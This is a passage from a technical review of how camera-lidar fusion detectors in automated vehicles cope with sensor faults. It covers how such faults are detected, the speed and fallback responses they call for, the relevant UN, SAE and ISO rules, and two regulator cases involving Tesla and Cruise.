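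They used similar records from the training scenes to build a map that predicts how reliable each sensor is in every BEV cell, given the cell's distance, direction and density of lidar points. They then added the map to existing detectors, froze the encoders and retrained the fusion stage. BEVFusion-MIT rose from 68.5 to 69.6 mAP, though the extra training alone accounted for 0.3 of the 1.1 points. TransFusion rose by 1.3 points. GAFusion, which already adapts its fusion to the scene, gained almost nothing.

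Engineers can inspect this map before a car drives, which they can't do with a router's hidden weights. However, all the detection tests used clean data. None of the map's three inputs describes the image, so the predicted camera reliability would stay the same if mud covered the lens.

Like MoME, SARFusion routes each query to a camera, lidar or joint branch based on nearby tokens, but its router also uses a scene vector computed from all the tokens. During training, a text encoder converts a short description of the weather and time of day into numbers, and the scene vector is trained to match them. The detector doesn't need a description once it is trained.

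Zhao and colleagues train the branches first, then the scene vector, then the router. Training everything at once gives 65.7 mAP on clean data, compared with 71.1 in stages. They suggest that an untrained router makes unstable choices while the branches are still poor, which disrupts the branches' training. Adding the scene vector raises mAP only slightly, from 70.8 to 71.1. Training the vector without text descriptions to match lowers the score to 69.6, which is worse than leaving the vector out.

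These ablations all use clean data. They can't show whether the scene vector helps in fog, which is its purpose. SARFusion as a whole does well in bad weather (mAP on the weather tests of Dong and Kang's nuScenes-C):

| Detector | Fog | Snow | Strong sunlight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 54.1 | 62.8 | 64.4 |
| MoME | 67.9 | 63.5 | 65.2 |
| SARFusion | 69.2 | 64.8 | 68.3 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their detector beats the next-best one, CMT, by 7.8 points in fog. But their comparison leaves out MoME, the closest design, and lists CMT at 61.4, whereas Park and colleagues list it at 66.3. Both papers give the same three scores for BEVFusion-MIT, so they probably used the same tests. If so, the lead over MoME in fog is 1.3 points. Zhao and colleagues also report that when one sensor fails, most queries go to the working sensor's branch, but they give no detection scores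 for that case.

### Adding a module to an existing detector

Retraining a complete detector is expensive, and a manufacturer would have to validate it again. Three designs from 2026 avoid retraining the whole detector. *ModalPatch* and the Post Fusion Stabilizer each add a module to the trained detector without changing it, while *SB-BEVFusion* retrains the layers after the encoders.

*ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) replaces missing features with predicted ones. It stores each sensor's features from the last six frames, estimates how they will change, and adds that change to the latest stored frame. A second step uses the camera and lidar features to correct each other, giving less weight to predictions with higher estimated uncertainty. The uncertainty estimate adds only 1.0 to 1.4 points of mAP, and most of the benefit comes from the memory of past frames.

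Li and colleagues removed each sensor's data independently with a probability of 10, 30 or 50% per frame. At 30%, both sensors are present in 49% of frames, only one in 42% and neither in 9%. ModalPatch raised UniBEV's score in this test from 48.9 to 56.6 mAP and CMT's from 42.9 to 58.8.

CMT's gain of 15.9 points is probably inflated. CMT scored 0.3 without lidar in these tests, but it reaches 38.3 after sensor-dropout training if the software leaves out the lidar tokens. Li and colleagues used zeros in place of the missing lidar data, which may explain the difference. Weighting CMT's usual scores by how often each case occurs gives about 55 mAP without any added module. UniBEV's gain is a fairer estimate because UniBEV has its own way of handling a missing sensor.

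Removing frames at random also produces mostly short gaps, averaging 1.4 frames when 30% of frames are removed. If a sensor stays off, ModalPatch has to predict from its own earlier predictions, and errors can build up. It is therefore better suited to brief dropouts, such as those caused by a loose cable, than to permanent lidar failure.

Dong, Thakkar and colleagues' own module, the Post Fusion Stabilizer, works on the BEV grid after the detector has merged the two sensors. It first corrects shifts in the overall strength of each feature channel, which darkness can cause. It then estimates a reliability for each cell, and finally adds a learned correction, mostly where reliability is low. The training target for a cell's reliability is the share of its lidar points that survive the simulated damage:

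$$T = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\text{points after damage}}{\text{points before damage}}\right)$$

The map thus learns about missing lidar points, but its training includes no direct label for bad images. The module changes almost nothing at first, so adding it doesn't disturb the trained detector. It takes about 6 ms per frame.

On BEVFusion-MIT, it raised mAP from 58.8 to 63.2 in very low light and from 60.0 to 63.6 with rain on the lens. Training used the same eight types of corruption as the test, so these gains may not carry over to other faults. In fog, which was not among the eight, the score rose from 54.1 to 67.9, level with MoME, though one of the eight does add haze to the images. On 200 frames from the team's own car, mAP rose from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night. The sample is small, but it comes from real sensors, and the test needed no retraining.

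The paper's NDS gains are less reliable. It lists the unmodified BEVFusion-MIT at 59.7 NDS on clean data, far below the usual 71.4, so part of the apparent improvement may come from a faulty baseline.

*SB-BEVFusion* combines camera and lidar data with a fixed average, so a foggy camera gets as much weight as a clear one. Another part of the car has to signal which sensor has failed. Retraining helped far more with a missing sensor than with damaged data. On five types of corruption from MultiCorrupt, the retention ratio rose from 0.749 to 0.768, and the average NDS rose only from 52.7 to 53.2.

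| Design | Base detector | Test (mAP unless marked) | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModalPatch on UniBEV | frozen | 30% of each sensor's frames missing | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| Post Fusion Stabilizer on BEVFusion-MIT | frozen | very low light | 58.8 | 63.2 |
| Post Fusion Stabilizer on BEVFusion-MIT | frozen | very few lidar beams | 12.1 | 17.5 |
| SB-BEVFusion | encoders frozen, rest retrained | five types of corruption (NDS) | 52.7 | 53.2 |

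Each row compares a detector with its own earlier version, so the gains are meaningful. The tests differ between rows, though, so the gains can't be used to rank the designs.

### The same detector, different scores

Scores from different papers can disagree widely even when the detector and the fault have the same names (mAP):

| Detector and test | Park and colleagues | Other paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
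| CMT, no lidar | 38.3 | 0.3 (Li and colleagues) |
| BEVFusion-PKU, no lidar | 0.0 | 12.4 (*Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*) |
| BEVFusion-PKU, 120° of lidar | 21.1 | 41.5 (same paper) |
| MoME, very few lidar beams | 55.0 | 23.1 (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues) |

The higher BEVFusion-PKU scores may come from a version trained on simulated lidar faults, since Liang and colleagues published results with and without such training. ReliFusion's lead with a 120-degree view is 3.4 points over the stronger baseline and would be 23.8 over the weaker one.

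The gap for MoME is harder to explain. It trails CMT by 9.5 points in the test by Dong, Thakkar and colleagues but leads it by 0.1 in the test by Park and colleagues. Park and colleagues kept four lidar beams. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues label their result as eight beams, but they describe keeping every eighth beam, which also leaves four. The scores could depend on which beams remain or on how many earlier sweeps the software adds to the point cloud. Running both versions of the test on the same trained network would show whether MoME can cope with sparse lidar.

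## How does a vehicle notice that a sensor is failing?

A vehicle's software checks the sensors in several ways, from reading simple status messages to comparing camera and lidar data. The simple checks work well for detecting a sensor that has stopped sending data. Dirt, drift and delay are harder to detect because data keep arriving and each sensor can appear normal when checked on its own.

The fusion detector can't identify a failing sensor on its own. UniBEV and CMT reach their published scores with a missing sensor only if other software leaves out that sensor's data. Some detectors automatically give bad data less weight, but Possenti and colleagues point out that this hides the fault without identifying the faulty sensor or the cause. Nothing then triggers a lens wash or a repair booking.

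The checks cover the four groups of failure unevenly:

| Check | Total loss | Partial loss | Spatial misalignment | Temporal misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-tests and heartbeats | yes | only faults inside the sensor | no | no |
| Message rate and timestamps | yes | dropped frames | no | yes, if timestamps are right |
| Content of the data | blank or empty data | yes | no | repeated frames |
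| Calibration monitors | no | no | yes | sometimes, but as a calibration error |
| Comparison with other sensors or the recent past | yes | if large or sudden | yes, but not always which sensor moved | if something in view moves |

### Self-tests and heartbeats

*Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) divides fault diagnosis into detecting a fault, locating it and judging its severity. Self-tests can do all three for parts inside the sensor, such as a laser that has lost power or a timing circuit that drops frames.

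A heartbeat is a regular signal that a program is still running. In ROS, an open-source framework for robot software, each sensor's driver program can publish the device's name, status and readings. A separate ROS monitor reports an error if a running program disappears.

A self-test limited to a lidar's laser, motor and electronics would still pass if mud covered the sensor. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* describes a car whose front lidar could detect almost nothing after one day of muddy off-road driving. When the testers covered a lidar with a similar amount of mud, the number of points it recorded on a test target fell by up to 99.9%.

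### Message rate and timestamps

Autoware, open-source self-driving software that runs on ROS, includes a monitor called *topic_state_monitor* that tracks the message rate of a stream and gives a warning if the rate drops. The monitor reports an error if the rate drops a lot, the stream stops, or no message has ever arrived.

Engineers have to set the limits for each sensor. By default, ROS's diagnostic topic monitor requires only one message a second, so a lidar that makes ten sweeps a second could lose nine of every ten and still pass.

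A constant delay doesn't change the message rate, so software has to detect it by computing each message's age, the present time minus the timestamp. This should catch delays like those at Zoox, where the sensors shared a synchronised clock. It fails if the computer timestamps the data only on arrival.

Possenti and colleagues' fault toolkit simulates a crashed camera driver by repeating the last good image and a crashed lidar driver by sending empty point clouds. If these messages arrive on schedule with fresh timestamps, the vehicle can detect the fault only by checking their content. Software can detect empty point clouds by counting points, and repeated images by comparing each image with the one before. Electronic noise makes two real images differ even when the car is parked, so an exact repeat almost certainly means that the stream has frozen.

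### Finding dirt on a camera lens

Side- and rear-facing cameras usually have no windscreen in front of them, so they get dirty easily. *WoodScape* (2019) includes 5,000 images in which annotators outlined the soiled areas. It separates opaque soiling, typically mud or dust, from transparent soiling, typically water or ice. NVIDIA's ClearSightNet network similarly distinguishes fully blocked regions from regions with reduced visibility, so that other software can trust the latter less.

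*TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each is soiled, which takes less computation than classifying every pixel. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found pixel-level networks more accurate than tile-level ones. They also found imprecise labels and data leakage in the WoodScape dataset, meaning that information from the test images had reached the training set. Earlier accuracy figures on this dataset are therefore probably too high.

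*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) gives a detailed account of false alarms and delay, although its detector is meant for spotting tampering with cameras, not for cars. It compares new frames with a reference that it updates only from clean frames, and several filters suppress alarms with harmless causes. The stress tests used generated clips of covered lenses and of changes that can look like a cover:

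| Test | With the safeguard | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden change in brightness | 22% false alarms | 77% false alarms |
| Change between day and night | none reported | 23% false alarms |
| Patterned lighting | no false alarms | some false alarms |
| Lens stays covered | alarm continues | alarm disappears |

The last row shows a basic problem with comparing an image with recent ones. If the reference keeps updating while the lens is covered, it comes to match the covered view, and the comparison no longer reveals the blockage.

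Over 103 detections, the detector's median delay was zero frames and its longest was ten, or 0.8 seconds at the nuScenes cameras' 12 images a second. These delays exclude covers that the detector missed, so they don't measure its detection rate. Its 22% false-alarm rate under sudden brightness changes would be a nuisance on a car that drives through tunnels.

A moving car can notice dirt on its camera because the dirt stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves past. A single image doesn't provide this cue. The patent *Camera blockage detection for autonomous driving systems* criticises single-image blur checks for missing small blockages and for raising false alarms when a clear view happens to look blocked.

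### Finding a blocked lidar

Autoware's *blockage diag* looks for regions of the lidar's view that return no echo. Location matters because a pulse sent towards the sky normally produces no echo, while one sent towards the road usually does. To detect dust, the program checks the part of the view where the ground should return echoes. It treats missing points there as noise and finds the affected area by shrinking and growing the dark patches in a depth image.

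Missing echoes can have harmless causes. Possenti and colleagues list wet asphalt, which absorbs laser light, and *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* adds glass, water and very dark surfaces. A puddle can therefore briefly cause a gap in the echoes similar to that from mud on the sensor, but the gap from mud persists as the car moves.

A blocked lidar can seem to improve. In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), a lidar with no cleaning system produced far fewer false detections from road spray after water droplets collected on it, because it could no longer pick up the spray. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) proposes a noise measure that uses the position and brightness of points and needs no training. Such a measure is useful for spray and dust, but a car would also need to count points to notice a lidar that returns none.

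A trained network is another option. *LiDAR Contamination Recognition Based on Optimized PointNet* reports over 99% accuracy in telling clean lidars from ones covered with mud or leaves, using recordings from city roads. At ten sweeps a second, even a 1% error rate per sweep would mean a wrong answer every ten seconds on average.

Autoware's default pipeline doesn't use its optional blockage check, according to Autoware's *point cloud* documentation. Engineers who turn the check on can test it with TIER IV's *Evaluate LiDAR diagnostics*, a tool that replays recorded drives and evaluates the resulting warnings about blockage or poor visibility.

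### Calibration monitors

A calibration monitor only has to decide whether the calibration is still good, which is easier than working out a correction. Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, project the lidar points into the camera image and pass the image and the projected points through two small networks. Training uses the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(1-y)\,D_i^2 + y\,\max(0,\,m-D_i)^2\Big]$$

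where D_i is the distance between the camera and lidar features at position i, N is the number of positions, and y is 0 for a good calibration and 1 for a bad one. The loss pulls matching features together and pushes mismatched ones at least a margin m apart. A third network then learns to classify the calibration from these features.

The tests used 4,541 frames from KITTI. The table gives the results for the hardest rotation errors, between 0.5 and 1 degree. The false-alarm rates follow from the published accuracy and recall, assuming equal numbers of good and bad examples:

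| Monitor | Bad calibrations detected | False alarms on good ones | Time per frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LCCNet, adapted for monitoring | 99.5% | about 27% | 97 ms |
| Network by Wei and colleagues | 99.96% | about 27% | 161 ms |
| *Cal or No Cal?* | 98.0% | 0% | 27 ms |

Missing 2% of bad frames for almost no false alarms is a good trade-off, because a calibration error usually persists and the monitor can catch it in the next frame. But zero false alarms in at most 4,541 good frames doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the frames are independent, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,500, or 24 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second.

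The good examples in this test had rotation errors of at most 0.1 degrees, and the bad ones had errors of at least 0.5. Tahiraj and colleagues didn't test the monitor between those values, a range that slow drift passes through. They also created the errors by changing the projection of the lidar points, so Zhu and colleagues' objection to calibration networks applies here too. The monitor may only have memorised the usual lidar pattern.

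Calibration monitors can also report a timing error as a calibration error. *Online Camera-LiDAR Calibration Monitoring and Rotational Drift Tracking* (Moravec and Šára, 2024) describes two monitors with accuracies above 98%. One uses earlier frames and is better at finding small errors, while the other has no memory and reacts faster to sudden ones. The second raised an alarm on a KITTI motorway drive, where lidar points extended past the edge of a bollard. Shifting the data by 5 ms, the time a car takes to travel 15 cm at 30 m/s, removed the error in that example. Recalibrating after such an alarm could spoil a good calibration.

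This probably explains the cautious settings in Autoware's calibration monitor. By default, it skips the check when the car drives faster than 3 m/s, turns faster than 10 degrees a second or has more than 100 objects around it. It accepts camera and lidar data up to about 0.1 s apart, so at 3 m/s the car could move 30 cm between the two. As a result, a camera knocked loose on a motorway may go unnoticed until the car slows to 3 m/s.

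### Which sensor has moved?

A camera–lidar monitor can't distinguish a moved camera from a moved lidar, though the two can affect a detector very differently. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) rotated either the lidar or the camera to produce the same error between the two sensors, and only rotating the lidar caused large losses in four fusion detectors. This supports the explanation that nuScenes-R and MultiCorrupt give conflicting results on misalignment because they move different sensors.

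FlowCalib identifies a rotated lidar from the car's own motion. When the car drives straight ahead, the points on a parked car or a wall should move straight back relative to the lidar. If the lidar has turned by an angle α, they also appear to drift sideways by

$$\Delta y = s\,\sin\alpha$$

where s is the distance driven. Over 10 m, an error of 1 degree produces a drift of 17 cm. A network estimates the motion of the points between sweeps and looks for this pattern. The method needs no camera, but it has to ignore moving objects. The tests removed these with the dataset's annotated boxes, which a car on the road doesn't have.

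### Disagreement between sensors and with the recent past

A broader check is to compare the sensors' detections. If the cameras keep detecting cars where the lidar detects nothing, the lidar may be failing. But healthy sensors also disagree often. In Cao and colleagues' nuScenes comparison, only one of the two detectors, camera or lidar, found 45% of the objects that at least one of them detected. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and software has to look for an unusual number of them in the same direction or over several seconds.

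With only two sensors, it is also hard to tell which one is wrong. Goelles and colleagues list other references to check them against, including a second sensor of the same type, a map of fixed objects, and positions broadcast by other vehicles. Radar can also serve as a reference, especially in fog. Fog can degrade both camera and lidar, so their outputs may agree even though both have missed the same car. Possenti and colleagues describe radar as highly resilient to bad weather, so it may still detect the car.

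Software can also compare the data with a prediction. *LiDAR-based Dynamic Blockage Prediction* (2026) learns from sequences of point clouds how a scene normally develops, to predict blockages and flag abnormal changes. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what the perception system would output under different faults and uses the robot's control commands to tell these faults apart. Steering helps because a turn should shift the camera image immediately, so a frozen or delayed image stands out.

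Possenti and colleagues warn that checks designed for single faults can miss combined faults. For example, a worn lidar scanner in fog can produce changing blind spots that look like ordinary variation in the scene.

### A late alarm or a needless stop?

Waiting before raising an alarm filters out puddles and spray, but it leaves the car driving with a bad sensor for longer. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a clean lidar looks blocked twice per hour of driving, for two seconds on average, and that the lengths of these episodes follow an exponential distribution. If the alarm sounds only after the lidar has looked blocked for T seconds without a break, the number of false alarms per hour is

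$$N(T) = \lambda\,e^{-T/\tau}$$

with λ = 2 episodes per hour and τ = 2 seconds. Suppose also that a real blockage occurs once in 1,000 hours.

| Wait before alarm | Distance driven at 15 m/s | False alarms per real blockage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | about 1,560 |
| 2 s | 30 m | about 740 |
| 5 s | 75 m | about 160 |
| 10 s | 150 m | about 13 |

Even after a ten-second wait, most alarms are false because real blockages are so rare in this example. With a five-second wait, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have about 1,600 false alarms daily. Adding sensors increases the number of false alarms, since every camera and lidar needs its own monitor.

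But the car can respond differently to different alarms. *SoilingNet* (2019) and *TiledSoilingNet* connect soiling detection to an automatic cleaning system. A needless wash does little harm, so the car can wash the lens after half a second and wait longer before deciding whether to stop. If the view is still blocked after the wash, a passing cause such as spray is less likely.

To choose real limits, engineers need real rates of faults and false alarms. They can use Possenti and colleagues' toolkit to measure detection rate and delay for each kind of fault, but nobody has matched the toolkit's severity levels to measurements of worn or broken sensors. Possenti and colleagues also caution against using the results as safety figures.

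### From separate checks to one decision

Autoware's *diagnostic graph aggregator* combines the results of individual checks and publishes which driving modes are available. A configuration file defines which modes depend on which checks. In an example from the Autoware documentation, the lidar is healthy, but a camera error puts the perception system and then the whole autonomous mode into an error state.

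That rule is simple and cautious, but it treats losing a camera like losing the lidar, although most fusion detectors lose far less accuracy without cameras than without lidar. A more detailed graph could report a dirty side camera as a warning and a blocked lidar as an error. To set it up, engineers would need to know how well their detector works in each of these states.

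## What does a vehicle do once a sensor has failed?

A vehicle with a failed sensor can clean or restart it, switch to a backup, drive on more slowly, hand over to a driver, or stop. The choice depends on how far the remaining sensors can detect objects and whether anyone on board is ready to drive. Even stopping requires working perception, because a car on a motorway can travel hundreds of metres after the failure alarm before it stops.

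### Cleaning, restarting and switching over

The mildest response is to wash the sensor, which works for mud, salt and insects. The sensor may measure little while the spray covers it, so the car should wash one sensor at a time, and only while others cover the same area. A restart interrupts measurement for longer. If a lidar takes 20 seconds to restart, a car at 15 m/s drives 300 m without it. Neither washing nor restarting fixes a worn bearing or a loose mount.

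A second sensor of the same kind can serve as a backup if its view overlaps with that of the first. A car with only one lidar has no such backup, so if the lidar fails, the car has to rely on its cameras, using either a fusion detector trained to work without lidar or a separate camera-only detector.

After the switch, the car has no backup for the next failure, so finishing a long trip is riskier than before, even if detection is as good as ever. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) includes loss of redundancy in its wording on the failures that manufacturers would report under new UN rules.

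### How much slower should the car drive?

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or oncoming traffic. It defines detection range as the distance at which the sensing system can reliably recognise a target, allowing for wear over the vehicle's life. The car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed that the system permits under current conditions, so the permitted speed has to fall if the detection range shrinks.

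The car needs a distance d to stop from speed v:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here t is the reaction time, from the moment the object comes into range until the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. Solving for the highest safe speed gives

$$v = -a\,t + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2\,a\,d}$$

Suppose a fault cuts the detection range from 150 m to 75 m. In the first row below, the vehicle reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², the hardest braking that Regulation 157 doesn't class as an emergency manoeuvre. The other rows show a slower system and a slippery road.

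| Reaction time | Braking | Safe speed, 150 m range | Safe speed, 75 m range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 131 km/h | 90 km/h |
| 1 s | 5 m/s² | 123 km/h | 82 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 103 km/h | 71 km/h |
| 1 s | 3 m/s² | 98 km/h | 66 km/h |

Halving the range lowers the safe speed by about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the car in the first row kept driving at 130 km/h with a range of 75 m, it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 98 km/h.

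The car can't reach the new speed instantly. Slowing from 130 to 90 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds and 85 m, and during that time the car is too fast for its sensors. It may have stored the obstacles it detected before the fault, but that doesn't help with one that enters the lane afterward.

Slowing down also makes it harder to reach the hard shoulder. If the system detects no car in the next lane, Regulation 157 requires it to assume that one is approaching from just beyond its rearward range, at up to 160 km/h. A lane change during an emergency stop must not force that car to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². If the speed limit is 130 km/h and the other driver brakes after 0.4 seconds, moving into a slower lane requires a rearward range of about 31 m at 130 km/h but 71 m at 90 km/h. A car with a blocked rear sensor may therefore have to stop in its lane.

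These figures suggest that a vehicle's driving restrictions should depend on which sensor failed. A car with a weak forward view should slow down, and one with a weak rear view should avoid changing lanes. A blocked side sensor matters most at junctions, so a robotaxi could choose a route with fewer of them.

### Why mAP doesn't give a detection range

A drop in mAP does not measure how much range a detector has lost. With lidar limited to the front 120 degrees, TransFusion keeps less than a third of its mAP, yet its range straight ahead could be unchanged. It is more dangerous to assume that range is intact because mAP is. The nuScenes benchmark scores cars only up to 50 m away, so a fault that cut the range from 150 m to 75 m could leave mAP almost unchanged.

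Engineers would have to measure range directly, for each sensor condition c and each type of object:

$$D_c = \max\{\,r : P(\text{object confirmed at distance } r \text{ or farther} \mid c) \ge 1-\varepsilon\,\}$$

In this formula, ε is the share of objects that the system may miss. A test would block the lidar or muddy the camera, then drive the vehicle towards a dark car, a pedestrian or a fallen load. It would record the distance at which the system reliably confirms the object and could start braking. Each approach counts as one trial, because a detector that misses a black car in one frame will probably miss it in the next. For every combination of fault and object, it takes about 3,000 independent approaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one object in 1,000. Simulation could reduce the work, but only if it reproduces the fault accurately.

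Regulation 157 requires the car to check its detection range continuously. One example it gives is checking whether the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range since the vehicle started. A single detection proves that the sensor can reach that far, but not that the system can recognize objects reliably.

### Who has to respond?

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines fallback as the user or the system either taking over the driving or achieving a minimal risk condition. The IT Law Wiki's *DDT fallback* reproduces this definition. A system failure that affects driving can trigger fallback, as can leaving the conditions for which engineers designed the system, such as a certain area or type of weather.

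The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) defines a minimal risk condition as one that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't or shouldn't finish its trip. In practice that means a stable stop, though the best place to stop depends on the road and on what still works. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticises the term as ambiguous. Few people would say that a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is at minimal risk.

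The main difference between Level 3 and Level 4 automation is who performs the fallback:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drives and watches the road | driver and system together, with the driver supervising | system | system |
| Responds to a failure | driver | user, when the system requests it | system |
| Decides whether and how to stop | driver | user | system |

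At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) adds that this person must react to evident failures in the vehicle, even without a request to take over. Unlike a burst tyre, a blocked lidar usually isn't evident to people on board, so for most sensor failures the handover depends on the car's own monitoring.

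SAE International's standard *J3016* (2016) gives examples for Level 3 and Level 4. A Level 3 car in a motorway traffic jam reaches a crash scene that it can't handle and asks the user to take over. The user drives around the scene, so the car doesn't need to reach a minimal risk condition. A driverless Level 4 vehicle in a city centre, which doesn't need anyone on board, has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

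A Level 4 design therefore has to keep enough sensing, computing and braking to finish the manoeuvre after any failure its engineers consider credible. A Level 3 design can eventually count on a person to take over, but it has to drive safely until then.

### What happens after a sensor failure under Regulation 157

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, with 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It covers systems that hand over to a driver, and it gives the most detailed public timetable for a sensor failure:

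1. The car checks itself for failures at all times. If it detects one that prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements, it immediately asks the driver to take over.
2. The request includes a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It becomes more urgent after four seconds at the latest.
3. The system keeps driving in the meantime. It may slow down, but it normally mustn't stop.
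4. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. It turns on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².
5. The car stops in the safest place that it can reach under the circumstances. It may not drive off again without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

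At Level 3, J3016 leaves the decision about stopping to the user. UNECE, however, requires the car to stop on its own if the driver doesn't react. Any system approved for more than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes while stopping, so that it can reach the hard shoulder.

The timetable is demanding for the fusion detector because the car has to detect obstacles throughout the manoeuvre, which takes 14 to 19 seconds. If the car holds 130 km/h during the ten-second wait, it travels 361 m before braking and another 163 m while braking, about 520 m in total. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 m.

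The system may skip the ten-second wait if the failure is severe. But under the regulation, a single sensor failure is severe only if something else also affects safe operation. The rule therefore assumes that the system can handle losing one sensor for a while. That would be wrong for a car with one lidar and a detector like TransFusion, which finds nothing without lidar points, unless radar or a separate camera detector could detect objects instead. A manufacturer has to show the approval authority's inspectors how the system handles failures, and a test with the lidar disconnected would be an obvious part of that.

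### The new UN rules are not yet in force

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle standards forum approved two nearly identical texts regulating fully autonomous driving, one for each of two international agreements. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations on the subject.

One text is a draft regulation with the provisional number 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It is not in force as of early December 2026. The countries that voted supported it unanimously, and a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expects it to enter into force in January 2027.

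The other text is a global technical regulation for countries such as the United States, which uses a different approval system. It has no direct effect on cars there. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text into national law.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, describes two categories of driving feature, those that need a fallback user and those that don't. If a required user is missing or doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' name for a minimal risk condition. "Mitigated" is more accurate for a car that has stopped in its lane because it couldn't get any farther, since stopping there reduces the risk but may not minimize it.

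The new rules are less specific than Regulation 157 about how to pass. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring of cars in service than on strict tests. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires the manufacturer to describe how each feature responds to failures, including through fallback operation, redundancy, different types of system, or removing functions. This allows the graded responses described above, but it sets no minimum for what a car must detect after losing its lidar.

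Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. It may stop in places ranging from its own lane to the shoulder, a motorway exit or the nearest parking spot. Reaching a parking spot could take minutes of driving with a failed sensor, so a car that plans to do this needs much better perception after the failure than one that stops in its lane.

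China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more prescriptive. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes it unsafe to reach the roadside.

### Faults and performance limits

Engineers use two standards to work out which sensor problems need a response. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the system isn't good enough for the situation or someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) discusses the two approaches in separate sections.

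Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in situations where it could do so, and whether the driver or others could prevent the harm. A higher rating requires stricter development and better protection against faults. When no driver is watching the road, the third factor does little to lower the rating.

The standard also considers time. The car has to detect a fault and respond before the fault can lead to a dangerous event:

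$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} \le t_{\text{tolerable}}$$

The car with a 150 m range might lose its forward view completely just as a stationary obstacle comes within that distance. At 60 km/h it needs 36 m to stop, which leaves 114 m, or almost seven seconds, to detect the fault. At 130 km/h it needs nearly all 150 m to stop, which leaves less than a tenth of a second. A blockage alarm that waits five seconds to avoid false alarms would be acceptable at 60 km/h but too slow at 130 km/h, unless another sensor detected the obstacle.

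ISO 21448 applies when a working lidar gets too few echoes from a black car in the rain, or when fog shortens the range of every sensor. No self-test will report an error, because nothing is broken, so engineers look for the conditions that trigger poor performance, then improve the system or restrict where and when it may drive.

Some of the failures in the benchmarks do not fit neatly under either standard. A lidar that stops sending data clearly belongs under ISO 26262, as do images that arrive late because of a software error. Mud on a working sensor fits better under ISO 21448. A camera that has slipped on its mount is harder to classify, because the fault is mechanical and the electronics still work. These distinctions hardly matter for the detector, since mud and a dead laser can both leave it without lidar points.

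### Two cases from US regulators' files

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based Level 2 system, after reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to find out whether the system detects poor visibility and responds appropriately. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to notice the problem, but a driver who trusts the system may not be watching closely enough.

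The other case concerns the stop itself. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. In its recall report to NHTSA, the company blamed collision-detection software that could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

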